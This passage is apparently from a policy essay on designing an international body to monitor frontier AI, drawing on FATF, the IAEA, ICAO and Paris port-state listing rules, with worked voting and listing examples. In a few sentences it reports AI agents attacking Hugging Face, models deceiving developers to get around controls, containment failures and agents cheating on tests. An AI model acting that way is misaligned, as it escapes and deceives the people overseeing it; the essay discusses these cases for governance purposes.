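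The refusal is defensible. A black list that includes countries for waging war is a less useful guide to money laundering, and one source told reporters that members had postponed the proposal to gather more evidence. But the case also shows that four sympathetic members can keep a state off the list indefinitely, whatever the evidence.

FATF's consensus rule protects a state from being listed, but it makes a bad rating in an evaluation report hard to remove. The plenary can change the assessors' text only by consensus, under procedures published in October 2024 (FATF, 2024). A country that dislikes its ratings therefore has to persuade everyone else.

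### Ways to share out influence

Consensus is one of several ways to give powerful states enough influence to keep them participating. The IAEA gives them this influence through seats on its 35-member Board of Governors. Each year the outgoing Board designates 13 members. Under the IAEA's statute these are the ten states most advanced in atomic technology, plus the most advanced state in each region not represented among the ten. The General Conference, where all member states sit, elects the other 22 by region for two-year terms. Every governor has one vote and nobody has a veto. A simple majority of those voting decides most questions, including whether a state has broken its safeguards obligations, while the budget needs two-thirds.

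An AI body could reserve seats for the states most advanced in AI, but it would need a measure of "advanced" that members could not manipulate for political reasons. In 1977 the IAEA's Board gave Africa's designated seat to Egypt instead of South Africa, which had a more developed nuclear industry but was under apartheid. Computing power in large data centres would be a more objective measure, although a state could hide some of it. The seats should also be easy to reassign. IAEA members agreed in 1999 to enlarge the Board to 43, but a quarter of a century later too few had ratified the change for it to take effect.

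Other organisations weight votes. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF), a country's votes depend mainly on its financial quota. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes, and since the largest decisions need 85 per cent, it can block them alone. The UN Security Council instead gives five states permanent seats and a veto. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Council votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on enforcement, so a permanent member can veto enforcement measures against itself.

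A hypothetical vote makes the differences clearer. The assessors of a 35-member body recommend black-listing state A, a leading AI power. A and its two allies, B and C, vote against, six members abstain because they depend on A's models, and 26 vote in favour. If votes are weighted by computing power, A has 30 per cent of the vote, B 6, C 4, the abstainers 12 and the supporters 48.

| Rule | Result | Reason |
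|---|---|---|
| Consensus of all members | Not listed | A, B or C can block it alone |
| Consensus, leaving out the accused state | Not listed | B or C can still block it |
| Recommendation stands unless everyone rejects it | Listed | One supporter is enough |
| Majority of votes cast, one vote each | Listed | 26 to 3 |
| Two-thirds of all members | Listed | 26 votes, with 24 needed |
| Weighted votes, majority of those cast | Listed | 48 to 40 |
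| Weighted votes, 85 per cent of the total | Not listed | A's 30 per cent blocks it |
| Permanent seat and veto for A | Not listed | A vetoes it |

Some of these results are fragile. If A threatened to cut off access to its models and three supporters abstained, the vote would fail under the two-thirds rule, with 23 votes, but still pass under the majority rule, 23 to 3. Under weighted voting, if supporters with 9 per cent of the votes abstained, the count would be 39 to 40, so A would need to frighten only one or two large states. If A's own votes were excluded, the other side would lead by 48 to 10 before any abstentions.

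Votes at the IAEA suggest that a majority can rule against a state even when great powers support it. In June 2025 the agency's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, although Russia and China voted against. But Iran is not a leading nuclear power. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspections only through voluntary agreements, so they could agree to majority voting knowing that the Board would mostly judge others. No comparable rule has made a great power accept a majority's verdict on its own conduct.

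The main difficulty in choosing a rule for AI is that the rules that would let the body list A are also most likely to keep A out, or to make it leave, as North Korea left the IAEA in 1994. A designer can reduce this difficulty by separating the rating from the listing. Ratings could follow FATF's practice, in which the assessors' findings stand unless everyone agrees to change them. Listing could require votes from two-thirds of all members, with the accused state unable to vote. A would then risk a listing only if it had few allies, but it could not suppress a bad report.

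### A body without the United States and China

The countries that signed the Finnish-Norwegian Call could found a body next year without waiting for either great power. They would agree on a standard more easily, and consensus would be less of an obstacle, because the states most likely to object would not be members. The European Commission could be a member in its own right, as it is in FATF, and would give the body a regulator with legal powers over developers that sell in Europe.

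But the members would have no right to inspect most frontier laboratories and could judge them only on their released models. The United States could also justifiably complain, as the Bahamas could have in 2000, that a club had judged it by rules it had no part in making. FATF's members in 2000 controlled the financial centres on which the listed jurisdictions depended, whereas a club of middle-sized AI states would have to rely on the combined size of its markets for leverage.

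A body founded without the United States and China may be most useful as preparation for a larger membership. FATF admitted Russia three years after listing it, and later gave newcomers real authority when a Chinese official held the presidency in 2019–20, directly after an American. The founders could reserve seats for the United States and China with the same rights as their own, and promise to review the standard when either joined. The review would reopen agreed text, but without it both countries would be asked to sign rules that others had written.

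Delayed membership also has drawbacks. China joined FATF 18 years after the body was created, and frontier AI may change greatly in far less time.

### A body with both

If the United States and China were both members, the body would cover most frontier AI development, and each would have a way to check on the other. Both already belong to FATF and accept evaluation by its members, even when relations between them are poor.

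The two rival powers would probably join only if listing required consensus, so neither would ever be listed, and each could also block the listing of its allies. The four countries that resisted the black-listing of Russia only had to withhold their agreement, and an AI body with two rival camps could deadlock in the same way over a much smaller state.

The worry about stolen secrets would also be greater, since an American government would be unlikely to let a Chinese assessor into OpenAI. The body could draw assessors from states with no frontier developer, or limit them to examining the national regulator. Either choice would leave it with less direct knowledge of the laboratories.

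A body that could not list the United States or China could still publish evaluations of them. FATF's members commit to evaluations that FATF then publishes, and an AI body could require the same commitment from every country that joins. For the United States or China, a critical public report might be the only penalty available, but foreign buyers, insurers and legislators would still learn something from it that neither government would volunteer. A body that included both countries without being able to list them would be worth having, provided that no member could delay or edit its own report.

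### Companies, civil society and money

FATF gives companies no seats, but it consults them on standards and meets them at a yearly forum. The May 2019 forum drew more than 300 people from finance, civil society and governments, according to FATF (2019). Its observers are official organisations such as the IMF, Interpol and development banks. FATF says a candidate for observer status should extend its reach into underrepresented regions or sectors. In June 2026 FATF admitted the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, a network of central banks and regulators from 83 developing economies.

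The case for giving developers a larger role than this in an AI body is that they know things governments don't. A regulator may need a developer's help to understand how a new model behaves. Private parties can even vote, as they do in the International Labour Organization, where each country sends two delegates for the government, one for employers and one for workers. That arrangement is tolerable because the workers balance the employers. In an AI body, a handful of companies would face no opponent as well organised as the trade unions, and they would be voting on whether to list themselves or their competitors.

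Trager and colleagues suggest a board of frontier states, other states, and members from the technical community and civil society, with no seats for companies. They do not say who would choose the members from outside government. If governments chose them, they might pick friends, so national academies of science and consumer groups could nominate candidates instead. Developers could sit on a technical committee that comments on draft standards, publishes its comments, and has no access to listing decisions.

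Companies would also gain influence through funding. There are so few frontier developers that an industry-funded body, such as the one Hassabis proposed, could face a budget shortfall if one stopped contributing. Staff would know this when writing a bad report on a developer, even if the developer made no threats.

Government funding does not guarantee independence either. FATF's members each pay an equal base fee plus an amount based on the size of their economies. According to U4, David Lewis, FATF's former executive secretary, complained of constant pressure to fill posts with members' staff instead of the best candidates. In a policy paper, Lin argued that members' political manoeuvring had exposed FATF to the interests of individual states, and called for independent oversight and a more diverse membership.

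A compulsory levy would be safer than voluntary contributions from developers. The International Maritime Organization charges its member states largely according to the tonnage of the ships on their registers. An AI body could charge each state according to the computing power in its large data centres and let the state recover the money from the operators. A company could then not withhold its share in protest at a listing, although its government still could. A reserve of two years' spending would let the body finish an evaluation even if its largest contributor stopped paying halfway through.

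## Setting the standard and the criteria for listing

The body needs a written standard to evaluate against and a rule for how bad the results must be before it considers a listing. Recent laws on frontier AI already contain most of a standard. For the rule, a designer can borrow from two very different models, FATF's and the one that port inspectors in Europe and Canada use for ships.

### Duties that several laws already share

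California passed the first of three similar state laws in September 2025. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), SB 53 requires certain developers to publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. In a safety framework, the developer describes which dangers it looks for and what it will do about them. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The heavier duties, such as updating the framework every year, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

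As first passed, New York's RAISE Act applied to models that took both more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The legislature then replaced much of the text with California's and cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*). New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Developers must notify the state within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will evaluate large developers (Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*).

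Unlike the other two laws, Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from disclosure to verification. The framework and audit duties begin only in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so it will be a while before anyone can judge how well the law works.

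The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice dates from July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but it explains how developers can meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security concerns the most capable models, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is one of them.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code |
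|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 | AI Act duties from August 2025 |
| Developers with the full duties | 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Revenue above $500 million | 10^25 operations, no revenue test |
| Safety framework | Published, updated yearly | Published | Published, updated yearly | Sent to the Commission; a summary published where necessary |
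| Incident report | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Independent check | None required | None required | Yearly audit | Outside evaluators test the model, with exceptions |
| Security of weights | Framework must describe it | Framework must describe it | Framework must cover cybersecurity | Developer must meet a stated security goal |

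All four texts require a framework and incident reports, so a monitoring body could adopt those two duties with little argument. Testing requirements vary more, because the American laws require developers to report the risk assessments they have done, while the European code requires particular kinds of evaluation. The 72-hour deadline for Illinois comes from the version of the bill that the legislature passed in May, as summarised in *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements*.

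The definition of an incident probably matters more than the deadline. California counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The European code calls for a report on a serious security breach within five days, whether or not it hurts anyone. It is unclear whether the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents would have required a report in California, because it injured nobody but the law does cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. A body that copied California's definition would miss many of the containment failures that the scientists asked to have recorded in their October letter.

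A reasonable minimum standard for developers would have five duties:

- publish a safety framework and follow it;
- test each frontier model before release and publish a summary of the results;
- tell the regulator about a serious incident within 72 hours, including stolen weights and containment failures that hurt nobody;
- protect the weights of unreleased models;
- undergo an independent audit every year.

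There is least experience with the audit, so the body could phase it in. States would have to put the five duties into law and give a regulator the staff and powers to enforce them.

The body would also have to decide whether to credit the United States for state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that three state laws have "effectively established a de facto national compliance standard", because developers operate their models in those states as well as everywhere else. New York's law covers any frontier model "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. An assessor could reasonably give the United States partial credit, more than its federal law would earn. The credit might not last, since Trump has issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI.

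These texts are all American or European. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, describes China's rules on generative AI services, labels for generated content, human-like chat services and AI agents. Those rules overlap only partly with the five duties. If the standard demanded American legal forms, China could complain, as small financial centres complained about FATF in 2000, that others had written the rules to suit their own practices. The standard should specify the result, for example that a regulator hears about every serious incident within three days, and let each state choose the legal means.

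### Laws on paper and results in practice

FATF rates a country's laws (technical compliance) separately from their results (effectiveness). Assessors rate the laws against each of the 40 Recommendations as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. They rate the results on 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities investigate and prosecute money launderers, as high, substantial, moderate or low.

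With one combined mark, a government could make up for poor results by passing more laws, which is usually much easier than improving results. Countries' effectiveness ratings are on average less than half as strong as their technical ones, according to the Basel Institute on Governance's *FATF grey list* (2025). Some of that gap may come from reforms too recent to have had any effect, but it fits the usual complaint that countries pass laws to satisfy the assessors. Separate marks also show a government whether the problem is a missing law, which parliament can fix, or an inactive regulator, which parliament can't.

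Assessors count only laws that are in force by the end of their visit to the country. They may mention a bill in the report, but it cannot raise a rating (FATF). Under the same rule for AI, the Illinois audit duty could not raise a rating before 2028. A softer rule would reward governments for announcing reforms and then postponing them, though the strict rule seems harsh on a legislature that has already passed its law.

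FATF (2022) allows for a country's circumstances in its assessment methodology. Assessors class each part of the financial sector as highly, moderately or less important, and concentrate on the more important ones. They start from the government's own assessment of its risks but should not accept it uncritically. Poverty or weak courts can explain a country's bad rating but do not excuse it. An AI body could weight developers in the same way, but it should do so by the capabilities of their models rather than by their sales. Otherwise, a small laboratory with a dangerous model would hardly affect the result.

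The closest equivalent to such a grading exercise for AI was published by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh in November 2026. Their team graded 24 countries on 22 indicators, in tiers from S (highest) to D (lowest). They assigned the tiers by answering yes-or-no questions about 130 specific facts, such as whether mandatory obligations for general-purpose models are in force. Like FATF, they assessed law and practice separately, and for indicators of implementation they looked for a record of enforcement, an incident response or an exercise.

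The results resemble FATF's. Sixteen of the 24 countries had relatively stable arrangements (tier S or A) for writing and updating standards. Only six had such arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and five for controls on deployment. Across institutions and organisation as a whole, 51 per cent of the grades were S or A, compared with 36 per cent for verification and compliance.

One weakness of the scheme is that a country reaches the top tier for its laws only if a regulator has penalised, banned or otherwise ruled on a specific AI product. A country gets a B if it has a strict law but its developers obey it and regulators have never had to investigate anyone. FATF has a milder form of the same problem. According to *FATF Gray-lists Kuwait, Papua New Guinea* (2026), assessors gave Austria low marks in a draft report partly because its authorities did not pursue enough cases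 against money launderers. A monitoring body should instead assess how the regulator responded to the breaches it knew of, and whether it looked for others.

The researchers also recorded "No" wherever they found no public evidence, so a secretive government and an inactive one could receive the same grade. They warn that a lack of public evidence does not prove that no arrangement exists. FATF's assessors can ask the government about such gaps. The companies that contributed to the report include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, which is a reason for caution about China's grades, but anyone can check them against the published criteria.

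Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh did not combine each country's tiers into a single score, and they say readers should not treat the results as a ranking. That probably made the exercise easier to accept in Beijing and Cambridge, where its two leaders work. A body that publishes lists has to go further and turn the grades into a decision on listing.

### FATF's tests for referral

FATF turns grades into a decision with fixed numbers. Once the plenary has discussed a country's evaluation, it refers the country to a review group if the ratings meet any one of four tests:

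- non-compliant or partially compliant on 15 or more of the 40 Recommendations;
- non-compliant or partially compliant on three or more of Recommendations 3, 5, 6, 10, 11 and 20;
- low or moderate on nine or more of the 11 outcomes, with at least two of them low;
- low on six or more of the 11 outcomes.

These figures come from the procedures as they stood in October 2024, and the Basel Institute on Governance gave the same four figures in February 2025. FATF (2022) has since amended the procedures, most recently in June 2026, so a drafter copying the numbers should use the newest version. In the previous round of evaluations, the count of poor technical ratings was 20.

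FATF treats the six Recommendations in the second test as essential. They cover the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, financial sanctions against terrorists, customer checks, record keeping and reports of suspicious transactions. A country that fails three of them could face review even if it does well on the other 34. Under the tests on outcomes, a country with good laws can also face review if those laws achieve little.

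Fixed numbers are predictable, but they mean a single rating can decide whether a country is reviewed. In the draft report that leaked before the February 2026 plenary, Austria had two low ratings and six moderate ones, so one more moderate rating would have brought it to the nine needed for review. Singapore had one low and six moderate, and Italy had three moderate and none low. The plenary may have changed these ratings before publication. Still, a government as close to the threshold as Austria was in the draft has a strong reason to fight over a single word in the report.

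Since October 2024, FATF has given priority for active review to referred countries that belong to FATF, have a high income by the World Bank's measure (excluding those with two or fewer banks), or have financial assets above $10 billion, up from $5 billion (FATF, 2024). Other referred countries wait in a pool, where their regional body follows their progress, but FATF can move them into active review at any time. FATF expected the change to halve the number of low-capacity countries it would list in the current round.

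The announcement exempts least developed countries from review unless FATF agrees that they pose a significant risk, but the procedures reverse that default. They put a least developed country with more than $10 billion in financial assets into the pool unless the review group reaches consensus that it does not pose a significant risk. Because FATF works by consensus, a single objector can keep a poor country out of review under the announcement's wording but can keep it in under the procedures. An AI body that wants to relieve poor countries should make exemption the default.

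The filter would need a different measure. Financial assets indicate how much harm a badly run banking system could do abroad. The nearest equivalent for AI is the computing power in a country's large data centres, together with the presence of a frontier developer. A poor country that hosts a big foreign-owned data centre would then rightly qualify for review, but it should get help and extra time, just as FATF can give the least developed countries two years to improve instead of one.

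Countries can also enter review without bad ratings. FATF reviews any jurisdiction that refuses to let its evaluation be published within a reasonable time. Any delegation can nominate a country if the delegation has "direct and specific knowledge" of, for example, a substantial threat, a serious weakening of the country's laws since its evaluation, or a persistent failure to cooperate with other countries. By early 2023, FATF had used the nomination route only once, for Pakistan in 2018, at the request of the United States.

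An AI body should be able to open a review after a specific event, such as an incident that a regulator knew about and did not report, or the repeal of a law on which a good rating depended. It would need such reviews more often than FATF does. FATF's current round of evaluations takes six years, and a country has three years afterwards to correct its faults. A frontier developer could release dozens of models in those six years.

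### A statistical rule from shipping

The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, an agreement between maritime authorities in Europe and Canada, ranks ship registries with a formula. Inspectors in the members' ports check foreign ships and detain those that are unfit to sail. The Memorandum counts the inspections and detentions of each registry's ships over three years and puts the registry on a white, grey or black list. A grey listing means only that the registry's record is not clearly better or worse than the norm. Unlike countries on FATF's grey list, these registries have not agreed to an action plan.

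The norm is that inspectors detain 7 per cent of ships. For a flag with N inspections, the limits are:

Black limit = Np + 0.5 + z√(Np(1−p))

White limit = Np − 0.5 − z√(Np(1−p))

Here p is 0.07, so Np is the number of detentions an average flag would have. The square root is the standard deviation, which measures how much that number would vary by luck alone. Multiplying it by z = 1.645 leaves an average flag only about a 5 per cent chance of crossing the upper limit by bad luck, and the same chance of crossing the lower limit by good luck. The 0.5 corrects for detentions being counted in whole numbers.

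For a flag with 100 inspections, Np is 7 and the standard deviation is √6.51, or about 2.55. Multiplying this by 1.645 gives 4.20. The black limit is 7 + 0.5 + 4.20 = 11.70, so 12 or more detentions put the flag on the black list. The white limit is 7 − 0.5 − 4.20 = 2.30, so two or fewer put it on the white list.

For 40 inspections, Np is 2.8 and the allowance for luck is 2.65. The black limit is 5.95, so six detentions are enough to put a flag on the black list. The white limit is 2.8 − 0.5 − 2.65 = −0.35. No flag can have fewer than zero detentions, so even a flag with none stays grey.

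| Inspections | Detentions for the black list | Detentions allowed on the white list |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 or more | Not attainable |
| 40 | 6 or more | Not attainable |
| 50 | 7 or more | 0 |
| 100 | 12 or more | 2 or fewer |
| 1,000 | 84 or more | 56 or fewer |

The row for 10 inspections is hypothetical, since the Memorandum leaves out flags with fewer than 30 inspections. It is the most relevant row for AI, which has few developers to inspect and where each visit takes a lot of expert time. If inspectors visited a laboratory twice a year and never found a fault, it would need 25 years to collect the 50 clean inspections the white list requires.

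Bad performers are also harder to detect with few inspections. Suppose a developer fails 20 per cent of its inspections, nearly three times the norm. With 100 inspections, the formula would black-list it about 99 times in 100. With ten, it would do so only about 32 times in 100, because the developer would usually have two failures or fewer. A few inspections can still identify a really bad developer, since an average one would be very unlikely to fail three out of ten. But they can't show that a developer is good, and they miss many that are merely poor.

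A tester can repeat automated tests of released models thousands of times at little cost, but the Paris formula treats every inspection as independent. Gray Swan's test of cheating agents runs each variant of its 25 scenarios five times. If a model tends to cheat in the same scenarios every time, five runs give the tester little more information than one, and the effective sample is closer to 25 than to the total number of runs. With a sample of 25, even a perfect record would not qualify for the white list. A body applying the formula to models would need many more scenarios, and would have to change them often enough that developers could not train for them.

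The evidence suggests using both kinds of rule. Statistical rules suit a published error rate for a model with a large and varied set of tests. FATF's approach of expert ratings with fixed limits is better for states and for what happens inside laboratories, because the numbers there will always be small.

### Rating State A

State A, a hypothetical example, is a middle-sized AI power (not the great power in the voting example) with two frontier developers, X and Y. Assessors rate its laws and its results on the five duties, and add a sixth line for the regulator itself.

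| Duty | Law on paper | Developer X | Developer Y | Result in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Compliant | Published and followed | Published, ignored for two releases | Moderate |
| Testing before release | Largely compliant | Tested three models out of three | Tested two out of four | Moderate |
| Incident reports | Compliant | Reported four incidents, all on time | Reported none; outsiders found three | Low |
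| Yearly audit | Non-compliant (law starts in two years) | One voluntary audit | No audit | Low |
| Security of weights | Largely compliant | Withstood a simulated theft | Withstood it, with small faults | Substantial |
| Regulator's staff and powers | Partially compliant (cannot enter laboratories) | One meeting a year | One meeting in three years | Moderate |

With six lines instead of FATF's 40 Recommendations and 11 outcomes, the tests need scaling down. Keeping FATF's proportions and rounding up, the body would refer a state if any of these were true:

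- three or more of its laws were non-compliant or partially compliant;
- two or more of the three essential laws (testing, incident reports and security of weights) had such a rating;
- five or more results were low or moderate, with at least two low;
- four or more results were low.

State A has two poor ratings for its laws, one fewer than the limit, and neither is in the essential group. If the body looked only at legislation, A would pass. But A also has two low and three moderate results in practice, five in total, so the body refers it. On FATF's model, A would then normally have a year to improve before the members decided whether to put it on the grey list.

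A's margin is as thin as Austria's. If the assessors had rated the regulator's work substantial instead of moderate, A would have had four poor results and avoided listing. The regulator met Y only once in three years, so even moderate looks generous, but A's government would certainly dispute the rating. The text should therefore say in advance what each rating requires, for example that a substantial rating for the regulator needs at least one inspection of every frontier developer a year.

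X's record is good, and the body has no reason to open a case against it. If the assessors had only counted reported incidents, X would have looked worse than Y, because X reported four and Y reported none. Assessors have to compare the reports with what outsiders know, or the standard will reward developers for not reporting. How they find out is a matter for evidence-gathering, but the criterion has to be the share of known incidents that the developer reported on time.

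Y should face a separate case, and any resulting entry would name the two untested models. This case needs no formula, although two failures out of four would exceed the Paris limit of 1.62 for four inspections if the Memorandum accepted so small a sample. The Paris formula allows for bad luck, such as a faulty lifeboat on a ship, but releasing a model without testing it is a decision. Deliberate breaches and hidden incidents should therefore count individually, with no allowance for chance.

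X might reasonably object that its government's rating is lower because of Y. This happens because the state is rated on its oversight, but the separate entries protect X from the worst of the effect.

### Where the criteria can fail

A developer can satisfy a duty to publish a framework by writing a vague one. SB 53 makes developers describe and follow their own frameworks, so a company can comply more easily by promising little. Illinois lists topics that the framework must cover, including cybersecurity, third-party evaluations and risks from a developer's internal use of its models, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50. But an auditor could still confirm that a framework covers these topics without judging whether its promises are adequate. The international standard should set some minimum content, such as a list of dangerous abilities that every developer must test for.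 A technical committee could keep that list up to date.

Compute thresholds go out of date even if nobody tries to evade them. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2028. It would be just as capable, but it would fall far below the thresholds in California and New York and barely exceed the European one. Training compute also leaves out the computing power a model uses while answering, which Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh note has significantly improved models' handling of complex problems.

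Revenue alone is no better as a criterion. It spares small companies the heavier duties, but it misses well-funded start-ups with no product and state laboratories, which can train frontier models without earning anything.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh define frontier AI by its capabilities, with no fixed threshold for computing power. Such a definition goes out of date more slowly, but a developer can't know before training whether it will apply to a model. The body could use computing power to decide when developers must notify the regulator, and capability tests to decide which models are subject to the full duties. It would also need to revise the computing power threshold every year. SB 53 partly provides for this by having a state department recommend changes to its definitions annually, starting in 2027.

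The Paris formula is also out of date. Inspectors have recently detained about 4 per cent of ships, but the formula still uses 7 per cent as the norm. A registry with 1,000 inspections can have 56 detentions and stay on the white list, so a registry with an average detention rate now counts as a good one. The Paris members may be happy with that, since a long white list avoids angering anyone.

An AI body would be hurt most if its powerful members set the listing criteria so that they themselves would not be listed. Of the 65 jurisdictions that FATF grey- or black-listed between 2010 and 2020, none belonged to the G7, and only Argentina and Türkiye belonged to the G20. Some of this reflects real differences in law and capacity. But during a review that began in 2019, FATF considered a tougher test for its own members, under which a low rating on any one of the 11 outcomes would have led to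 review. Press reports from early 2023 said the test would have led to review of the United States after its 2016 evaluation, and also of Canada, Austria, China and Saudi Arabia. Britain supported the test, but other members blocked it, and one person familiar with the talks said their reasons seemed self-interested.

There were reasonable arguments against the proposal. Reviewing so many members at once would have left reviewers less time for the worst cases, and a grey list that included half the G20 might have meant little. However, based on their ratings in the leaked drafts of February 2026, Austria and Singapore would both have qualified for review under the rejected test, while neither qualified under the existing tests.

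FATF's filter of October 2024 does not change this, because it only sorts countries whose ratings have already met one of the four tests.

The temptation to set limits with particular countries in mind would be greater in AI, because the drafters could quickly work out how the United States and China would score under any proposal. They should therefore set the limits before the first evaluation begins and make referral automatic, as FATF does when a country's ratings meet one of its tests. Members could spare a country that had failed only by voting to do so and publishing their reasons. Changes to the limits should apply only from the next round, so that no government could change the limits for its own evaluation after seeing its draft report.

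Nominations would need similar safeguards, since they let members choose which state to target. FATF requires the nominating delegation to explain its reasons and supply supporting material at least a month before the review group meets. An AI body could also publish the nomination and require members to show that they had applied the same test to themselves. For example, a state that nominated another for hiding a containment failure would have to say how many of its own developers' failures it had reported that year.

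## Gathering the evidence

In the State A example, developer Y reported no incidents, and the assessors discovered the omission only because outsiders had found three. A monitoring body needs more reliable ways to find out what happened. It can collect reports from developers, send officials from other governments to review a regulator, employ its own auditors, or put inspectors and measuring devices inside laboratories and data centres. The more intrusive methods reveal more, but they are expensive and governments resist them.

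### Developers' own reports

Since February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich democracies, has collected voluntary reports from AI companies on how they manage risk. The scheme comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 launched in 2023 and which produced a code of conduct with 11 actions for developers. The questions in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* follow those actions. The first version had 39 questions, on topics such as risk assessment, information security and incidents. Completing the pilot of a revised version took about three to four hours, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, so the time required keeps few companies away.

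According to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page kept by an American advocacy group, 25 organisations had published reports by 4 May 2026. OECD (2025) named Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the participants. On 28 May the OECD launched a revised questionnaire, with different questions for companies that build models and companies that only use them. OECD (2026) reported that more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it. The list of pledges includes Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as the operator of the Paris metro and a preparatory school, but not Anthropic.

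*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examines the 24 reports submitted by late November 2025, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Most did not separate practices already in place from plans, and companies that described their safety tests rarely gave error rates or other results. Some of the developers best able to give detail gave less of it and linked to their own published documents, which they can change later. Only one organisation wrote mainly about particular models. These weaknesses are partly due to the questions, many of which had the form "Does your organisation do X?"

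A monitor reading such a report from Y would learn that Y had an incident procedure, but not that Y had hidden three incidents. The scheme also has no Chinese developers, because participants must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or a related AI partnership, or has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI.

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* says that participants strongly object to any ranking of the reports because it could penalise honesty and discourage companies. They have a point, since a simple count of reported incidents would have favoured Y over X. But a body that publishes lists cannot avoid grading, so it should grade reports on whether they are true and complete, and never on how good they make the developer look.

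Gathering the evidence requires questions with checkable answers: which models the developer trained above the threshold, when it tested and released each one, how many incidents it had, and who audited it. A senior executive should sign the developer's report, and a false answer should itself count as a breach. The report would then be a declaration that others can check.

### Review by other governments

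FATF's mutual evaluations put officials from other countries in charge of the checking. The timetable below comes from FATF's procedures of October 2024.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7 months before the visit | The country submits its account of its laws and risks, and FATF asks other governments how well it cooperates with them |
| 6 months before | The assessors propose which risks to concentrate on |
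| 5 months and 3 months before | The assessors send two drafts of their analysis of the laws |
| 4 months before | The country submits evidence of results |
| Visit | 13 to 16 working days, including 9 or 10 days of meetings |
| Within 5 weeks of the visit | The assessors send a first draft of the whole report, and the country has 4 weeks to reply |
| 16 weeks before the plenary | A second draft goes to the country and to outside reviewers, who have 3 weeks to comment |
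| At least 9 weeks before | The assessors and the country meet face to face for a day and a half |
| 6 weeks before | All members receive the report |
| Plenary, at least 29 weeks after the visit | Members discuss the report for 3 to 4 hours and adopt it |
| Normally within 6 weeks of adoption | FATF publishes the report |

The team usually has five or six assessors, including at least one expert each in law, finance and law enforcement. Normally three reviewers, none from the assessors' own countries, check the draft for errors and for consistency with earlier reports. They cannot change the text, but the assessors must answer their substantive comments.

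The assessed country has to prove that it complies, according to FATF (2022). If it misses its deadlines, the assessment team can finish the report with whatever information it has. An AI body should copy this rule, because without it a government could avoid a bad rating by not answering letters.

A FATF evaluation takes at least 60 weeks from first submission to plenary. The visit alone takes 65 to 96 expert-days, which the assessors' own governments supply. Members that have not supplied their share of experts by June 2031 will have to pay instead. The plenary meets three times a year and normally handles two or three reports each time, so FATF can complete 36 to 54 evaluations in its six-year cycle. Its 38 member jurisdictions take up most of that capacity.

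The assessors read documents and hold interviews, sometimes with banks and other private parties without officials present. They learn a great deal about how a regulator works, but they are not investigators and seldom discover misconduct that the regulator has missed. RUSI's *Opening the Door* points out that Britain got the best results of any country in 2018 yet remained an attractive place for illicit money.

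RUSI, a British research group, blames part of this on FATF listening only to governments and the businesses they regulate. Britain has invited researchers and charities to take part in its next evaluation, with a visit planned for June 2027. In June 2026, FATF staff trained them at the Treasury in London in how to submit evidence. An AI body should take outside evidence from the start, since independent testers and security companies will often know about a failure before the regulator does.

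### A standing audit staff

ICAO runs its audits of aviation regulators from its own headquarters, using trained auditors, some of them borrowed from member states. The auditors check a state's aviation authority against eight elements of safety oversight, such as its laws, its technical staff and its ability to resolve safety problems. According to ICAO, they carried out about 40 audits a year in the cycle that ended in 2010. At that rate, they would need nearly five years to visit all 193 member states.

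ICAO then moved to continuous monitoring. Its *USOAP Report 2022–2024* describes how states report through an online system, ICAO chooses where to send auditors based partly on risk, and shorter missions check whether a state has fixed the faults found earlier. ICAO says that by January 2025 it had carried out audits or similar activities in 187 states, which together oversee 99 per cent of international air traffic.

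A country's rating can change between full audits. South Africa scored 91.23 per cent in a full audit in 2023, and a mission in April 2026 raised this to a preliminary 95.12 per cent, according to the South African lawyers Nagiah, Geldenhuys and Laher. Under FATF's procedures, a country normally waits three years for a verdict on whether it has fixed its main weaknesses.

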